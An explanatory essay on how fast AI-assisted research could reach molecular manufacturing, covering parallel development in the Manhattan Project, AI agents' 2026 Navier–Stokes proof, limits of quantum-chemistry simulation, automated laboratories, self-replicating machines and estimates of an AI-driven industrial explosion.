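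The three methods began as alternatives, but by the spring of 1945 they were working in series, with S-50 feeding K-25 and K-25 feeding Y-12. The Department of Energy says it took all three to make enough uranium for the only uranium bomb of the war. If Groves had picked only one method in 1942, he probably wouldn't have had that bomb by August 1945.

According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, by the end of 1945 the government had spent just over half of the project's $1.89 billion on these bets: $512 million on K-25, $478 million on Y-12 and $16 million on S-50. K-25 turned out to enrich uranium more cheaply than Y-12, and the National Park Service says that many of the Y-12 machines had shut down by the end of 1946.

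Each additional method would have helped less than the one before. If each method has an independent 50% chance of working in time, two methods give a 75% chance that at least one will work, three give 88% and four give 94%. A fifth adds only three percentage points. Lenfle says that economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, also found that the gain drops quickly after three or four attempts. One of them, Nelson, argued in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) that trying several approaches in parallel made most sense for large technical advances when nobody knew which approach was best and prototypes were cheap compared with the final system.

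Early mechanosynthesis fits that description well. Ten groups with the same funding as Moriarty's, each using a different surface or tool, would together have cost only about 3% of Freitas's budget for a complete nanofactory.

Developing several methods in parallel saves time mostly when a developer would otherwise have to wait for a result, because the developer can build them before knowing which is best. It helps less when the developer is short of a material. The Nuclear Museum says that a single magnetic separator of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to produce one gram of uranium-235. To produce it faster, the Manhattan Project needed both better separators, which Ernest Lawrence developed from his cyclotron, and a huge plant full of them.

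Pursuing several approaches at once also helps little when the result depends on a tool that does not exist yet. The Manhattan Project was also making plutonium, and Los Alamos planned to set it off by firing one piece into another, as in a gun. In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a test reactor at Oak Ridge. This plutonium split spontaneously five times as often as the tiny samples made in a cyclotron, and by July the laboratory knew that a plutonium gun would never work. It needed plutonium from a reactor to discover this.

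Los Alamos already had a small group working on a backup design, which used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. Oppenheimer moved most of the laboratory onto it, and the project tested the bomb successfully a year later. The group's early work gave the laboratory a head start, but the project still had to build the reactor, make the measurement and do most of the redesign in that order.

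### A problem with nothing to build

In mathematics, the physical part of the formula almost disappears. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's AI agents proved in September 2026 that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Under a smooth outside force, the speed of a fluid that starts at rest can grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether this could happen.

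The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Another AI system then took 17 hours to write the proof in a form a computer could check. All the design, building, testing and analysis happened on computers. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports a cost in the "millions of dollars".

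Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do about 100 years of work in total. One agent might have needed less time than that, since some of the agents probably repeated each other's work. But the total gives a sense of how much thinking a developer can now fit into half a week if the problem divides well.

Even this work had serial steps. OpenAI first gave the agents several problems, including an easier one about fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the easier problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. It also used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. This is an example of Trammell's parallelization technology, because it let thousands of agents benefit from each other's progress.

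The 88 hours may not cover all the thinking behind the proof. OpenAI began after hearing rumours that other people had solved two famous problems. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's proof used a method similar to one that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted their method after learning of their progress. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the mathematicians' work before it was released.

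If the agents had needed the result of one month-long laboratory experiment before they could finish, the work would have taken about 34 days instead of less than four. Even with ten times as many agents, it would have taken at least 30 days.

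## How far calculation can replace physical tests

OpenAI's agents could do all their testing on computers because a proof consists of symbols. Nanofactory developers work with atoms, so they can replace a physical test with a calculation only if the calculation predicts the result well enough.

In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a good enough thinker can find ways to avoid much of the wait for results. They accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait, as Amdahl's law implies.

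Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein as their main historical example. Astronomers tested his theory of gravity on new data in 1919, when they photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait for the photographs, because the theory already explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory didn't fully account for.

Einstein was looking for a general law, and astronomers had already measured Mercury's orbit. A nanofactory developer instead needs to predict what a particular object will do. As titotal points out, physicists already know the laws that govern atoms, but using them to make such a prediction can take an impossible amount of computing.

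### Six ways to wait less

Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways to reduce the number of tests needed or make them faster. The first stage of Freitas and Merkle's route, in which a microscope adds carbon two atoms at a time, is a good example to apply them to.

Calculation can rule out some bad designs without physical tests. *Horizontal Ge-Substituted Polymantane-Based C2 Dimer Placement Tooltip Motifs for Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2006) compares 24 carbon-placing tools by calculation alone. This works less well when two outcomes are nearly equal, as with the two bonds that compete in CBN's carbon transfer. A simple bond-strength calculation by Cowie and colleagues slightly favoured the wrong bond, although their fuller simulation of the transfer gave the correct result.

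Checking each operation takes several microscope images, so faster imaging would help a lot. *Generative Image Restoration and Super-Resolution using Physics-Informed Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a model that reconstructs detailed images from quick, rough scans, which also give the tip fewer chances to change. If each image took ten seconds instead of a minute, one microscope could get through the three million operations needed to demonstrate a one-in-a-million error rate in about seven years instead of 40. But a model that fills in missing detail might hide an unfamiliar defect, and 11 of CBN's failures were features that nobody could identify.

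Running many rough tests at once works well in some fields. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a team that tested 30 catalysts in parallel in two hours. A mechanosynthesis developer would need 30 microscopes to do the same, or an array of tips that nobody has built.

Combining tests is more promising. CBN's tool molecules land at random on the silicon, so a chemist could probably put several designs on one surface and try them all in one session. But one accident could then spoil several tests. In CBN's work, a bad approach stripped the hydrogen from a large area of the chip.

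Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest building devices that speed up testing. For example, a researcher could order one bacterium engineered to make many drugs instead of ordering each drug separately. This is a good idea for the protein route, where bacteria already do the manufacturing. On the diamond route, the equivalent device is the tiny, fast mechanism that the slow microscope is supposed to build, so it would come too late for the early tests.

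Finally, a developer can skip a test by designing for every likely result. Yudkowsky and Soares cite early GPS satellites, which could keep time with or without Einstein's correction. This gets harder with more open questions, because ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Adjustable settings, such as how deep a tool presses, can cover many of these combinations, but they don't help if an answer determines what material the machine should be made from.

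### A tool that failed in one simulation and worked in another

Freitas, Merkle and their colleagues designed a tool that holds a pair of carbon atoms between two germanium atoms on a small diamond-like cage. The tool is meant to press the pair against bare diamond until it bonds, then pull away and leave the pair behind. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand, gluing it to the foundation and then ripping your hand away.

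The patent *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture* includes the text of an early study of this tool. The team simulated about 250 atoms and found that bonding the carbon to the diamond was easy, since it released 3.69 electronvolts. Detaching the tool from the carbon was harder. Carbon on the diamond with the tool gone had 0.66 electronvolts more energy than carbon still on the tool, so the carbon tended to return to the tool.

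The team then simulated pulling the tool away, five times with germanium in the tool and five times with silicon instead. The tool left its carbon behind in one of the germanium runs and none of the silicon runs. The study's calculations took more than 50,000 processor-hours in total.

Five runs are too few to estimate precisely how often a tool works. One success in five is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 62%. Each run lasted only a trillionth of a second. If the tool moved 0.3 nanometres in that time, it was travelling at 300 metres per second, much faster than anyone would move a microscope tip.

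A later study, *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, came to a different conclusion. The team moved the tool in small steps and found that the germanium version worked at room temperature. The silicon version was controllable only at 80 degrees above absolute zero, and a tin version placed its carbon reliably but was left bent. The calculations took over 100,000 processor-hours, according to Christine's Foresight Institute post, *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface*.

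Both studies used the same software and the same basic approximation, so differences in how they simulated the pulling probably explain much of the gap between their results. titotal found it strange that the tool would always end up in the higher-energy state, but didn't feel qualified to reject the result. No laboratory has published a test of this tool on diamond, so the question is still open.

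The later simulations were still useful because they gave microscope builders a target for positioning accuracy. An isolated carbon pair could be placed up to 0.05 nanometres off in one direction and 0.1 in the other. For a pair going into a gap between two others, the limit was 0.03 nanometres in the tighter direction.

### Why accurate calculations stay small

Electrons repel one another, so an exact calculation can't deal with them one at a time. Suppose a program represents space as a grid with ten points in each direction, which gives 1,000 possible positions for one electron. Two electrons then have a million possible arrangements. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom together have 28 electrons, which gives 10⁸⁴ arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

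Both tool studies used density functional theory (DFT), which avoids this problem by calculating the overall density of electrons instead of every arrangement. However, DFT has to approximate how the electrons affect one another. Better approximations usually take longer to compute, and the extra time grows quickly with the size of the object.

titotal illustrates this with a simple form of DFT and a more accurate method called GW. With *N* electrons, the simple method's computing time grows roughly as *N*³ and GW's as *N*⁴. The table shows how long each might take on the same 128-core computer.

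| Electrons | Simple DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A 250-atom model of a carbon tool and surface has up to about 1,000 electrons, leaving out the inner electrons, which take little part in bonding. By the same count, a solid nanoblock in Phoenix's design would have more than five billion. GW still isn't exact. In tests that titotal cites, it was about 8% off for diamond's band gap, an energy that determines how a material conducts electricity and absorbs light.

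Small errors in energy can cause large errors in predicted reaction rates. The rate of a reaction with an energy barrier *E* is roughly proportional to *e*^(−*E*/*kT*), where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature *kT* is about 0.026 electronvolts, so an error of 0.1 electronvolts in the barrier changes the predicted rate about fiftyfold. This problem affected the first tool study's calculation of whether two loaded tools would stick together. The calculated barrier for germanium was 1.86 electronvolts, high enough to prevent sticking. But according to the patent, the method may have overestimated the barrier so much that the reaction could happen at room temperature.

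Researchers can save time by using slow, accurate methods only where they need the accuracy. Cowie and colleagues used DFT for the reacting atoms and a faster method for the atoms around them. The gears and conveyors of a later nanofactory should need even less quantum chemistry, because their bonds aren't supposed to change. Engineers can model them with simple forces between atoms. So calculation may replace more physical tests when designing these machines than when finding the reactions that build them.

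Researchers also use machine learning to speed up simulations. They run DFT on many small arrangements of atoms, then train a model to predict the forces directly. The model is much faster than DFT, so it can simulate larger objects for longer. But it inherits the errors of the DFT calculations it learned from, and it may fail on arrangements unlike its examples. This is a concern for mechanosynthesis, which depends on strained, half-broken bonds that ordinary materials rarely contain.

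The catalyst team that ran 30 tests in two hours combined calculation with experiment in this way. It used a program called AdsorbML, which estimates how strongly molecules stick to a surface using machine-learned forces. The team used AdsorbML to help train a second model that predicted which catalysts would work. Chemists could then edit the second model by hand when they knew something about the reaction that the model left out. Calculation helped the team choose which catalysts to test, but the team still had to make and test them.

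Even a perfect calculation wouldn't have given Moriarty's group a clean diamond surface or an undamaged tip. titotal expects practical problems like these to remain a bottleneck, since somebody still has to order parts, prepare samples and work out what went wrong.

### Why protein prediction succeeded

Protein folding is the best evidence that a calculation can replace experiments people once thought unavoidable. Finding one protein's structure in a laboratory could take months or years. In 2020 the AI company DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 could predict many proteins' structures from their amino-acid sequences about as accurately as experiments could measure them.

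AlphaFold did this by learning patterns that connect sequences to shapes, rather than by simulating every electron, which would have been hopeless. This weakens titotal's argument, because a problem can require far too much computation to solve from the basic equations and still have an undiscovered solution that requires little.

But DeepMind trained AlphaFold on a public database of about 170,000 protein structures, which biologists had spent about half a century measuring. In Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, Brad Ringeisen, who heads the Innovative Genomics Institute, credits AlphaFold's success to this large and carefully curated collection. He worries that other researchers will train AI on whatever data they already have instead of paying for better data.

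Mechanosynthesis has no comparable set of experimental results. The four sets of CBN experiments described earlier total 763 recorded attempts, all on silicon and all by one company. *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, by Freitas and Merkle, covers 65 reaction sequences, but its results are calculations, so a model trained on them would reproduce any errors they contain.

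Collecting more data might not take very long. At seven minutes per attempt, one microscope running continuously could record 170,000 outcomes in a little over two years, and ten could do it in about three months. Getting varied data would be harder. A protein structure gives the positions of thousands of atoms, while repeating the same carbon transfer mostly gives a more precise success rate. To learn general rules, a model would need results from many different tools and surfaces, which chemists would have to make first.

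### What automated laboratories have achieved

Robots can shorten the wait when an experiment is unavoidable. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory mixes powders, bakes them and uses X-rays to identify the product. An AI system then chooses the next recipe. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes a 17-day run that produced 36 target compounds.

Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which builds robotic laboratories. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a glowing protein without living cells, and Ginkgo's robots made and measured the mixtures. The table compares these projects with three others, including an automated film-making system described in *Infrastructure First* (2026).

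| Laboratory | What it tests | Pace | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | Recipes for inorganic materials | About 2 successful compounds a day in the 17-day run | Now about 100 times as fast as one researcher |
| Ginkgo with GPT-5 | Mixtures for making a protein | 36,000 in two months, or about 600 a day | No speed given; protein cost 40% below a published benchmark |
| Recursion, a drug company | Images of treated cells | Up to 2.2 million a week, or about 314,000 a day | None given |
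| Automated film-making | Thin films for devices | Up to 6,048 a day | None for the same task; a chemist rarely runs more than 10 reactions a day |
| Catalyst team | Catalysts that convert carbon dioxide | 30 in two hours | None given |

The A-Lab figure is the only direct comparison of speed, and it is between a robotic laboratory and a single researcher. Speed also made checking harder. The A-Lab's 2023 paper needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether its materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. A jammed rack or a spilled sample can still stop the robots until a student logs in to fix the problem.

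In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 took about an hour per round to analyse the results and design the next experiments. Even over ten rounds, this work would have taken only ten hours, less than 1% of the two months, so faster thinking would have saved almost no time. Better thinking might have reduced the number of rounds. GPT-5 also made at least one basic mistake. When the researchers offered it new ingredients, it included so many that some of its recipes called for a negative amount of water.

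*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of laboratories that use machine learning to choose experiments and robots to run them. It compared the number of experiments needed to reach a given result when machine learning chose them with the number needed by a simpler method. The median reduction was sixfold, for example from 60 experiments to ten.

A developer shouldn't expect a project to finish six times sooner because of this. Many of the studies used random choices as the simpler method, and a human expert would usually do better. The counts also often leave out the experiments needed to set up the laboratory. Random tests can all run at once, while guided ones have to wait for earlier results. With enough equipment, 60 random tests finish in the time of one, but ten guided tests in a row take ten times as long. Guided testing saves the most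 time when equipment is scarce, as it is in mechanosynthesis.

Most automated laboratories can run only the procedures their builders planned for. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, tried to remove this limit with AI agents that set up new experiments. The agents build a simulated copy of the laboratory from photographs and equipment models, practise in it and then control the real robots. In one test, the agents prepared a plate of 96 small wells to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow. They planned the robot's movements, sealed the plate and loaded it into a measuring instrument. A person supplied the initial information and approved the plan. The plate then had to stay at 60°C for eight hours while the crystals grew.

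Yudkowsky and Soares cite robots trained purely in simulation as evidence that thought can replace physical tests. Bai and colleagues found that such training worked for carrying objects around the room, but gripping and inserting them to within a millimetre still took trial and error on the real robot, because small errors in the simulation mattered. The carbon-placing tool would need to be about 20 million times more precise than that.

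Building an automated laboratory also takes time. The US Department of Energy is paying Ginkgo to build one with 97 robots in Washington State, due to open by 2030. Protein designers don't have to wait for it, because Ginkgo already sells remote experiments from $39 a run, but there is no such service for mechanosynthesis.

### AI agents at the microscope

AI agents have begun to operate scanning tunneling microscopes, the kind of instrument that mechanosynthesis depends on. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, asked agents to prepare a microscope's tip until it could show individual atoms. An operator can't see the end of the tip directly, so they have to take an image after each attempted repair to find out whether it helped.

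After some training from a human expert, an AI agent repaired a deliberately damaged tip in 71 minutes. Another agent, using a different AI model and a different tip, succeeded in 116 minutes. It gave its tip two identical voltage pulses, and the first made the tip worse while the second sharpened it, so the agent could only learn what a pulse would do by trying it. Preparing a tip can take an expert hours, but the team didn't time a person on the same task, so it's unclear how much faster the agents were.

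The agents did worse with faults they couldn't see. The team bent one tip without telling the agent, and the agent tried everything it could but never worked out the cause. A human expert then took over and also failed to get a good image, so the available measurements may not have been enough for anyone.

In another run, an agent worked for 222 minutes and gave up because every area it could reach was dirty. After a person rotated the sample by hand, which the software could not do, the agent finished in 29 minutes. When the motor that moves the tip across the sample jammed, one agent ordered 6,000 steps, but the tip moved only about 6.5 nanometres. The agent had at first guessed that the tip had gone off the edge of the crystal, and a person had to tell it about the jam.

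Better instruments would have helped more than faster thinking in some of these cases. A camera might have shown the bent tip, a motor could have rotated the sample, and a position sensor would have revealed the jam immediately. Software can already do some of the routine work. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes a microscope whose software learned by trial and error to move molecules and arranged them in a pattern that imitates graphene. The software learned first from stored data and then kept improving on the real instrument.

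### Better instruments and the Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares's best example of people removing a bottleneck is the Human Genome Project, begun in 1990 to read all of human DNA. Its researchers expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. According to the supplement, they finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and did most of the mapping in the last two years with better methods and equipment.

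A forecast based only on the pace of the early years would have been far too pessimistic. But the researchers spent most of the 13 years reaching their later, faster pace, and the project finished only 13% sooner than planned. Faster thinkers might have designed the better machines earlier, though they would still have had to build and test them.

DNA is also unusually easy to divide up. Laboratories can read thousands of fragments at once because reading one doesn't depend on the results from the others. A faster microscope would similarly speed up the first stage of mechanosynthesis, because many of the tests in that stage repeat the same reaction. The later stages are harder to divide up.

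## What self-replication speeds up and what it does not

A thousand microscopes would finish a long series of repeated tests far sooner than one. If each microscope could build another, ten rounds of copying would turn one into 1,024. This is the attraction of self-replicating manufacturing, in which a production system can make all of its own machines. A nanofactory developer would need self-replication anyway, because no other method could produce 10¹⁷ fabricators in a reasonable time.

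### Von Neumann's machine

It isn't obvious that a machine can copy itself. Machines seem to make only things simpler than themselves, as when an assembly line makes cars. A machine that copied itself would also seem to need a complete description of itself. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, recount how the mathematician John von Neumann dealt with these objections. He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, with an arm and a tape of instructions. The machine picks up a part and checks whether it is the one the tape calls for. If not, it throws the part back and tries another. When it has the right parts, it joins them. Once it has built a second machine with a blank tape, it copies its own tape onto the blank one and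 switches the new machine on.

The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine follows its instructions to build the body, then copies them without following them. Cells use DNA in much the same way.

But von Neumann's machine is supplied with fairly advanced parts. He pointed out himself that the problem becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. The NASA study gives the example of a robot that only has to push a fuse into a second, otherwise complete robot, which counts as self-replication in a sense even though somebody else did nearly all the work.

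A production system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can supply itself. The fuse robot's closure is close to zero.

### A factory for the Moon

The NASA study came out of a 1980 summer workshop, where a team designed a factory that would build more factories on the Moon. Closure matters a great deal there, because anything the factory can't make has to arrive by rocket. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a version that grows outwards in a circle from a 100-ton "seed". Paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and bring in soil. One section extracts useful elements from the soil, another turns them into parts and electronics, and a third assembles the parts into machines.

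If such a factory could make 95% of its own mass, each 100-ton copy would still need five tons from Earth. Ten rounds of copying would produce 1,023 new factories, which would need about 5,100 tons of imports. The last round alone would need half of that, so the factories could soon multiply only as fast as rockets could supply them.

The missing 5% would probably be the hardest part to make. Most of a factory's mass is in fairly simple things like floors, frames and pipes. Computer chips weigh almost nothing, but making them takes very pure silicon, special chemicals and a lithography machine. If the designers add a chip plant to the factory, the factory has to be able to copy that too. The NASA team proposed to look for such gaps, fill them and then check the enlarged factory again.

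Automation alone doesn't solve this problem. Freitas and Zachary mention a Japanese plant, due to open in 1980, where robots would build other robots with only about 100 people supervising. The plant would still depend on other factories for its materials.

A designer can also leave a gap on purpose. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that people on Earth could have controlled the lunar robots directly. The factory would then have copied its machinery but received much of the necessary information from outside.

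### A printer that prints most of a printer

*RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes a real machine that makes many of its own parts. The machine is a cheap 3D printer that lays down melted plastic filament in layers, and it can print the plastic parts for another RepRap, which a person then assembles. Adrian Bowyer, who started the project, didn't aim for a machine that could copy itself without help. He noted that almost every living thing depends on other species, as clover depends on bees, and he expected people to help the printer reproduce because it would make useful things for them.

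The team avoided printing methods that needed lasers or inkjet heads because the printer probably couldn't make either. They still had to buy steel rods, screws, belts, motors and electronics. Some parts are difficult for the printer to make. The nozzle, for example, has to stay solid at the temperature that melts the plastic, so the printer can't make it from that plastic.

Bearings and chips are harder still. A later RepRap grips the filament between a motor shaft and a ball bearing, which needs precision-ground steel balls that a plastic printer can't make. The printer's nozzle is half a millimetre wide, more than 20,000 times the width of the 22-nanometre features chipmakers were printing at about the time the RepRap paper came out.

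*Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, a thesis on the first version of RepRap, estimated that the share of self-made parts could soon rise to 67%. Three new tool heads, for resin, conductive metal and flexible plastic, might bring it to 94%. The thesis left motors, cable, a heating element and some of the electronics to the far future. The RepRap website puts the share at 70% and says later versions should make their own circuits, but not the chips.

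These percentages understate the remaining work because they are based on the number of parts, so a plastic bracket counts as much as a processor. Going from 67% to 94% would take three tool heads, but the last 6% would take something like a semiconductor industry.

RepRap nevertheless spread quickly. Jones and colleagues estimate that people had built about 4,500 machines in two and a half years. That is about twelve doublings from a single machine, or one every eleven weeks. People did the assembly, and existing factories could easily supply motors and chips for 4,500 machines, though they couldn't have supplied them for 4.5 billion. Low closure does little to slow copying until the outside supplies run short.

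### Seventeen rounds of copying

A molecular machine made almost entirely of carbon might have fewer gaps to fill, because one kind of fabricator could make most of its parts. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, J. Storrs Hall worked out how quickly such machines could multiply and what they should build.

If a machine takes *s* operations to build and has *n* working units that each perform *a* operations a second, it can copy itself in *s*/(*na*) seconds. Giving it a second arm doesn't shorten this time if that also doubles the number of operations needed to build it. Specialised units help because they can be simpler and faster than a general-purpose arm.

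Hall compared two extreme designs. The simple one is a robot arm of about 10 million atoms that receives its instructions from outside. It places 100 atoms a second, so it copies itself in about 28 hours. The complex one contains about 100 kinds of tiny assembly line. It has 2 trillion atoms, but it places a million billion atoms a second and copies itself in two milliseconds.

The developer starts with one simple arm. Hall worked out how long different plans would take:

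| Plan | Time |
|---|---|
| Build the complex system with one arm | More than 600 years |
| Copy the arm until the arms together place 10²⁰ atoms a second | 69 days |
| Copy the arm 17 times over, then have all the arms build the complex system | 21.5 days |

In the last plan, 17 rounds of copying take 472 hours and produce 2¹⁷, or 131,072, arms. Together they place about 13 million atoms a second, so they finish the complex system in another 42 hours. That system then doubles 17 times in 34 milliseconds, reaching an output that the simple arms would take 69 days to reach.

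The best time to stop copying follows from a short calculation. Let *R* be the size of the target divided by the size of one arm, which is 200,000 here. After *k* rounds there are 2ᵏ arms, and each can build its own size in one round. The total time, measured in rounds, is

*k* + *R*/2ᵏ

One more round of copying adds 1 to the first term and halves the second. The total is smallest when 2ᵏ is about 0.69 × *R*, so the arms should stop copying when their combined size reaches about 69% of the target's. For Hall's numbers, that means 17 rounds. Stopping after 16 would add about 15 hours, and stopping after 18 would add about seven.

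### What Hall's first arm has to do

Hall's timeline begins after somebody has built a working arm by hand. At seven minutes per pair of carbon atoms, one of the microscopes in Ottawa would need about 67 years to place the 5 million pairs in an arm of ten million atoms.

The arm would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose any misplaced atom ruins a copy. An arm that makes one mistake in every 10 million atoms will produce a working copy about 37% of the time. The number of arms would then grow by 37% a round instead of doubling, and reaching 131,072 would take 38 rounds, or about 44 days, which is slower but still useful. At one mistake per million atoms, only about one copy in 22,000 would work, and the number of arms would hardly grow. Copying can make up for a poor yield once the arm is nearly reliable enough, but it doesn't make the arm more reliable.

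Hall let his system get raw materials, energy and instructions from outside. He also supplied the early versions with reactive tips and small starting blocks of diamond. The tips may be this system's equivalent of RepRap's chips. Each of CBN's tool molecules places one carbon pair, so an arm that used them would need 5 million for each copy, and chemists would have to make all of them.

His paper ends with advice for anyone who already has another way of making molecular parts, such as self-assembly. The advice is to start by building a machine that assembles these parts, because it can copy itself for as long as the supply lasts. That machine can then build others that make the parts, and the system's closure rises as it grows.

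### Zeno's Factory

Hall next considered a long series of designs, each 5.8 times as complex as the one before but able to copy itself twice as fast. The best plan is to run each design for two rounds of copying, then have the resulting four machines build the first machine of the next design.

The first design takes about 100 hours to produce the second. The second takes 50 hours to produce the third, the third takes 25, and so on. However many designs there are, the total never exceeds 200 hours, because 100 + 50 + 25 + … adds up to 200. Hall suggested calling this "Zeno's Factory", after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve endless series of shrinking steps.

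By about the 25th design, the copying time would fall to a few milliseconds. Hall expected the series to fail at about that point, because nobody could deliver materials, energy and instructions fast enough. His growth factors imply that the 25th machine would weigh roughly 400 grams. To copy itself in six milliseconds, it would have to take in about 70 kilograms of raw material every second.

He thought the designs would run out well before that. The tenth machine would have about 12 minutes to produce the eleventh, which leaves no time to design the eleventh after seeing how the tenth performs. All the designs "need to be ready essentially at once", so the real limit is how long they take to design.

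If developers had to test each new machine for a month before settling the next design, the 24 steps from the first design to the 25th would take two years, of which copying and building would account for about eight days. Developers could avoid the tests only by predicting the behaviour of 24 untried machines well enough to finish all the drawings in advance.

### Robots that build robots

Unlike Hall's arm, factories full of ordinary machines already exist. An industrial explosion is a rapid rise in physical production driven by automated factories building more factories. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how fast it could go.

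They expect the first gains to come from using human workers better. AI could coach manual workers, organise factories better and free office workers to do physical jobs. They estimate that these changes could raise physical output about tenfold, but only once. After that, growth would depend on robots and other machines that can build more of themselves.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time of such machines in two ways. The first compares the value of what factories produce in a year with the value of the factories themselves. In 2022 American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output could become new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Running factories day and night would shorten this time, while construction delays and the cost of labour would lengthen it. They then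 assume that very capable AI managers could make the process two to four times faster, which brings the doubling time to a year or less.

The other estimate concerns how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would cover its cost in five months. But a rapidly growing industry would have to build new factories quickly, which costs much more than using existing ones. With that cost and cheaper AI management included, the estimate is again about a year.

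Both methods have weak points. Much of what factories make is food, medicine and clothing, and a dollar's worth of these goods can't be turned into a dollar's worth of machine tools. The robot calculation uses today's wages, which would fall if robots became plentiful. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and in one passage they put the initial doubling time at "a few years" instead of one. They point out that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was strong, so a doubling time of one year is not drastically faster than past growth.

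They also expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. In most of the industries they looked at, production had to double between one and ten times before costs halved. For the economy as a whole, it took three doublings. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

This is the least secure part of the estimate. When production grew in the past, engineers also had more years to test improvements, and the historical figures don't separate the effects of production and time. A factory that completes three doublings in three months will have made as many robots as one that took years, but its engineers will have had much less time to find out how the robots wear.

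### Growth rates from government tables

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses much more detailed data. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), assumes that AI can do all human work, through robots where necessary, but that production methods stay as they were in 2017.

Suppose a simplified economy has $100 worth of buildings and machines and produces $90 worth of goods a year after paying for materials. Replacing worn-out equipment takes $10, which leaves $80 for new equipment. If the owners invest all $80 and keep reinvesting what the new equipment makes, capacity doubles in about ten months. If people consume $45 of the output, $35 is left to invest and doubling takes about two years.

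A real economy can't reinvest that freely, because it needs particular goods in particular amounts. Binder uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with tables of the equipment and buildings they use. Von Neumann had worked out how to find the fastest growth such an economy can sustain. His method is to find a mix of industries in which each makes just enough for all of them to grow at the same rate.

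Binder finds that this economy could double roughly every year. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, the technical version, accounts for higher mining costs and for delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. With these included, the doubling time is 1.2 years if factories run at emergency levels, or nine months if they never stop. If half the output went to consumption, Binder puts the doubling time at 20 months.

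The cost of robots hardly affects these results. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks, yet the economy would still take about a year to double, because it also has to reproduce its power stations, steelworks and machine shops. If factories kept running as they do now, making all labour free would shorten the doubling time only from about 15 months to 14.

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such fast growth. It makes plenty of consumer goods but few of the machine tools it would need to build more of everything else. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models the shift to a new mix and finds that energy production doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later, if half of output goes to investment and new equipment takes six months to come into use. Tearing down existing buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most.

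In a simpler model in the same article, the economy doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national output into a separate automated sector, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about seven years because the automated sector reinvests everything it makes.

### How far to trust the one-year figure

Binder's and Forethought's results agree, but they aren't independent. Both rely on American figures for capital and output, and Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for pointing them to the first of their methods.

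Using the whole economy largely solves the closure problem that defeats RepRap. Chips need fabrication plants, refined silicon and machine tools, and Binder's tables include the industries that make all of these. Even the United States isn't fully closed, though, because its chipmakers buy their EUV machines from the Netherlands.

The bigger concern is that the tables use dollars and averages, which implies that ten times the chip output needs ten times the equipment and nothing else. A reader of Part 1 objected that chipmaking is extremely complex, has long lead times and could well hold everything else back. Binder answered that chips make up a small part of the necessary capital, and that building more capacity can compensate for long lead times. But he also said he hadn't studied the question in detail and that a larger sector could hide a bottleneck. RepRap gives some reason to worry,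 because the lack of a chip can stop a printer even if the chip is cheap.

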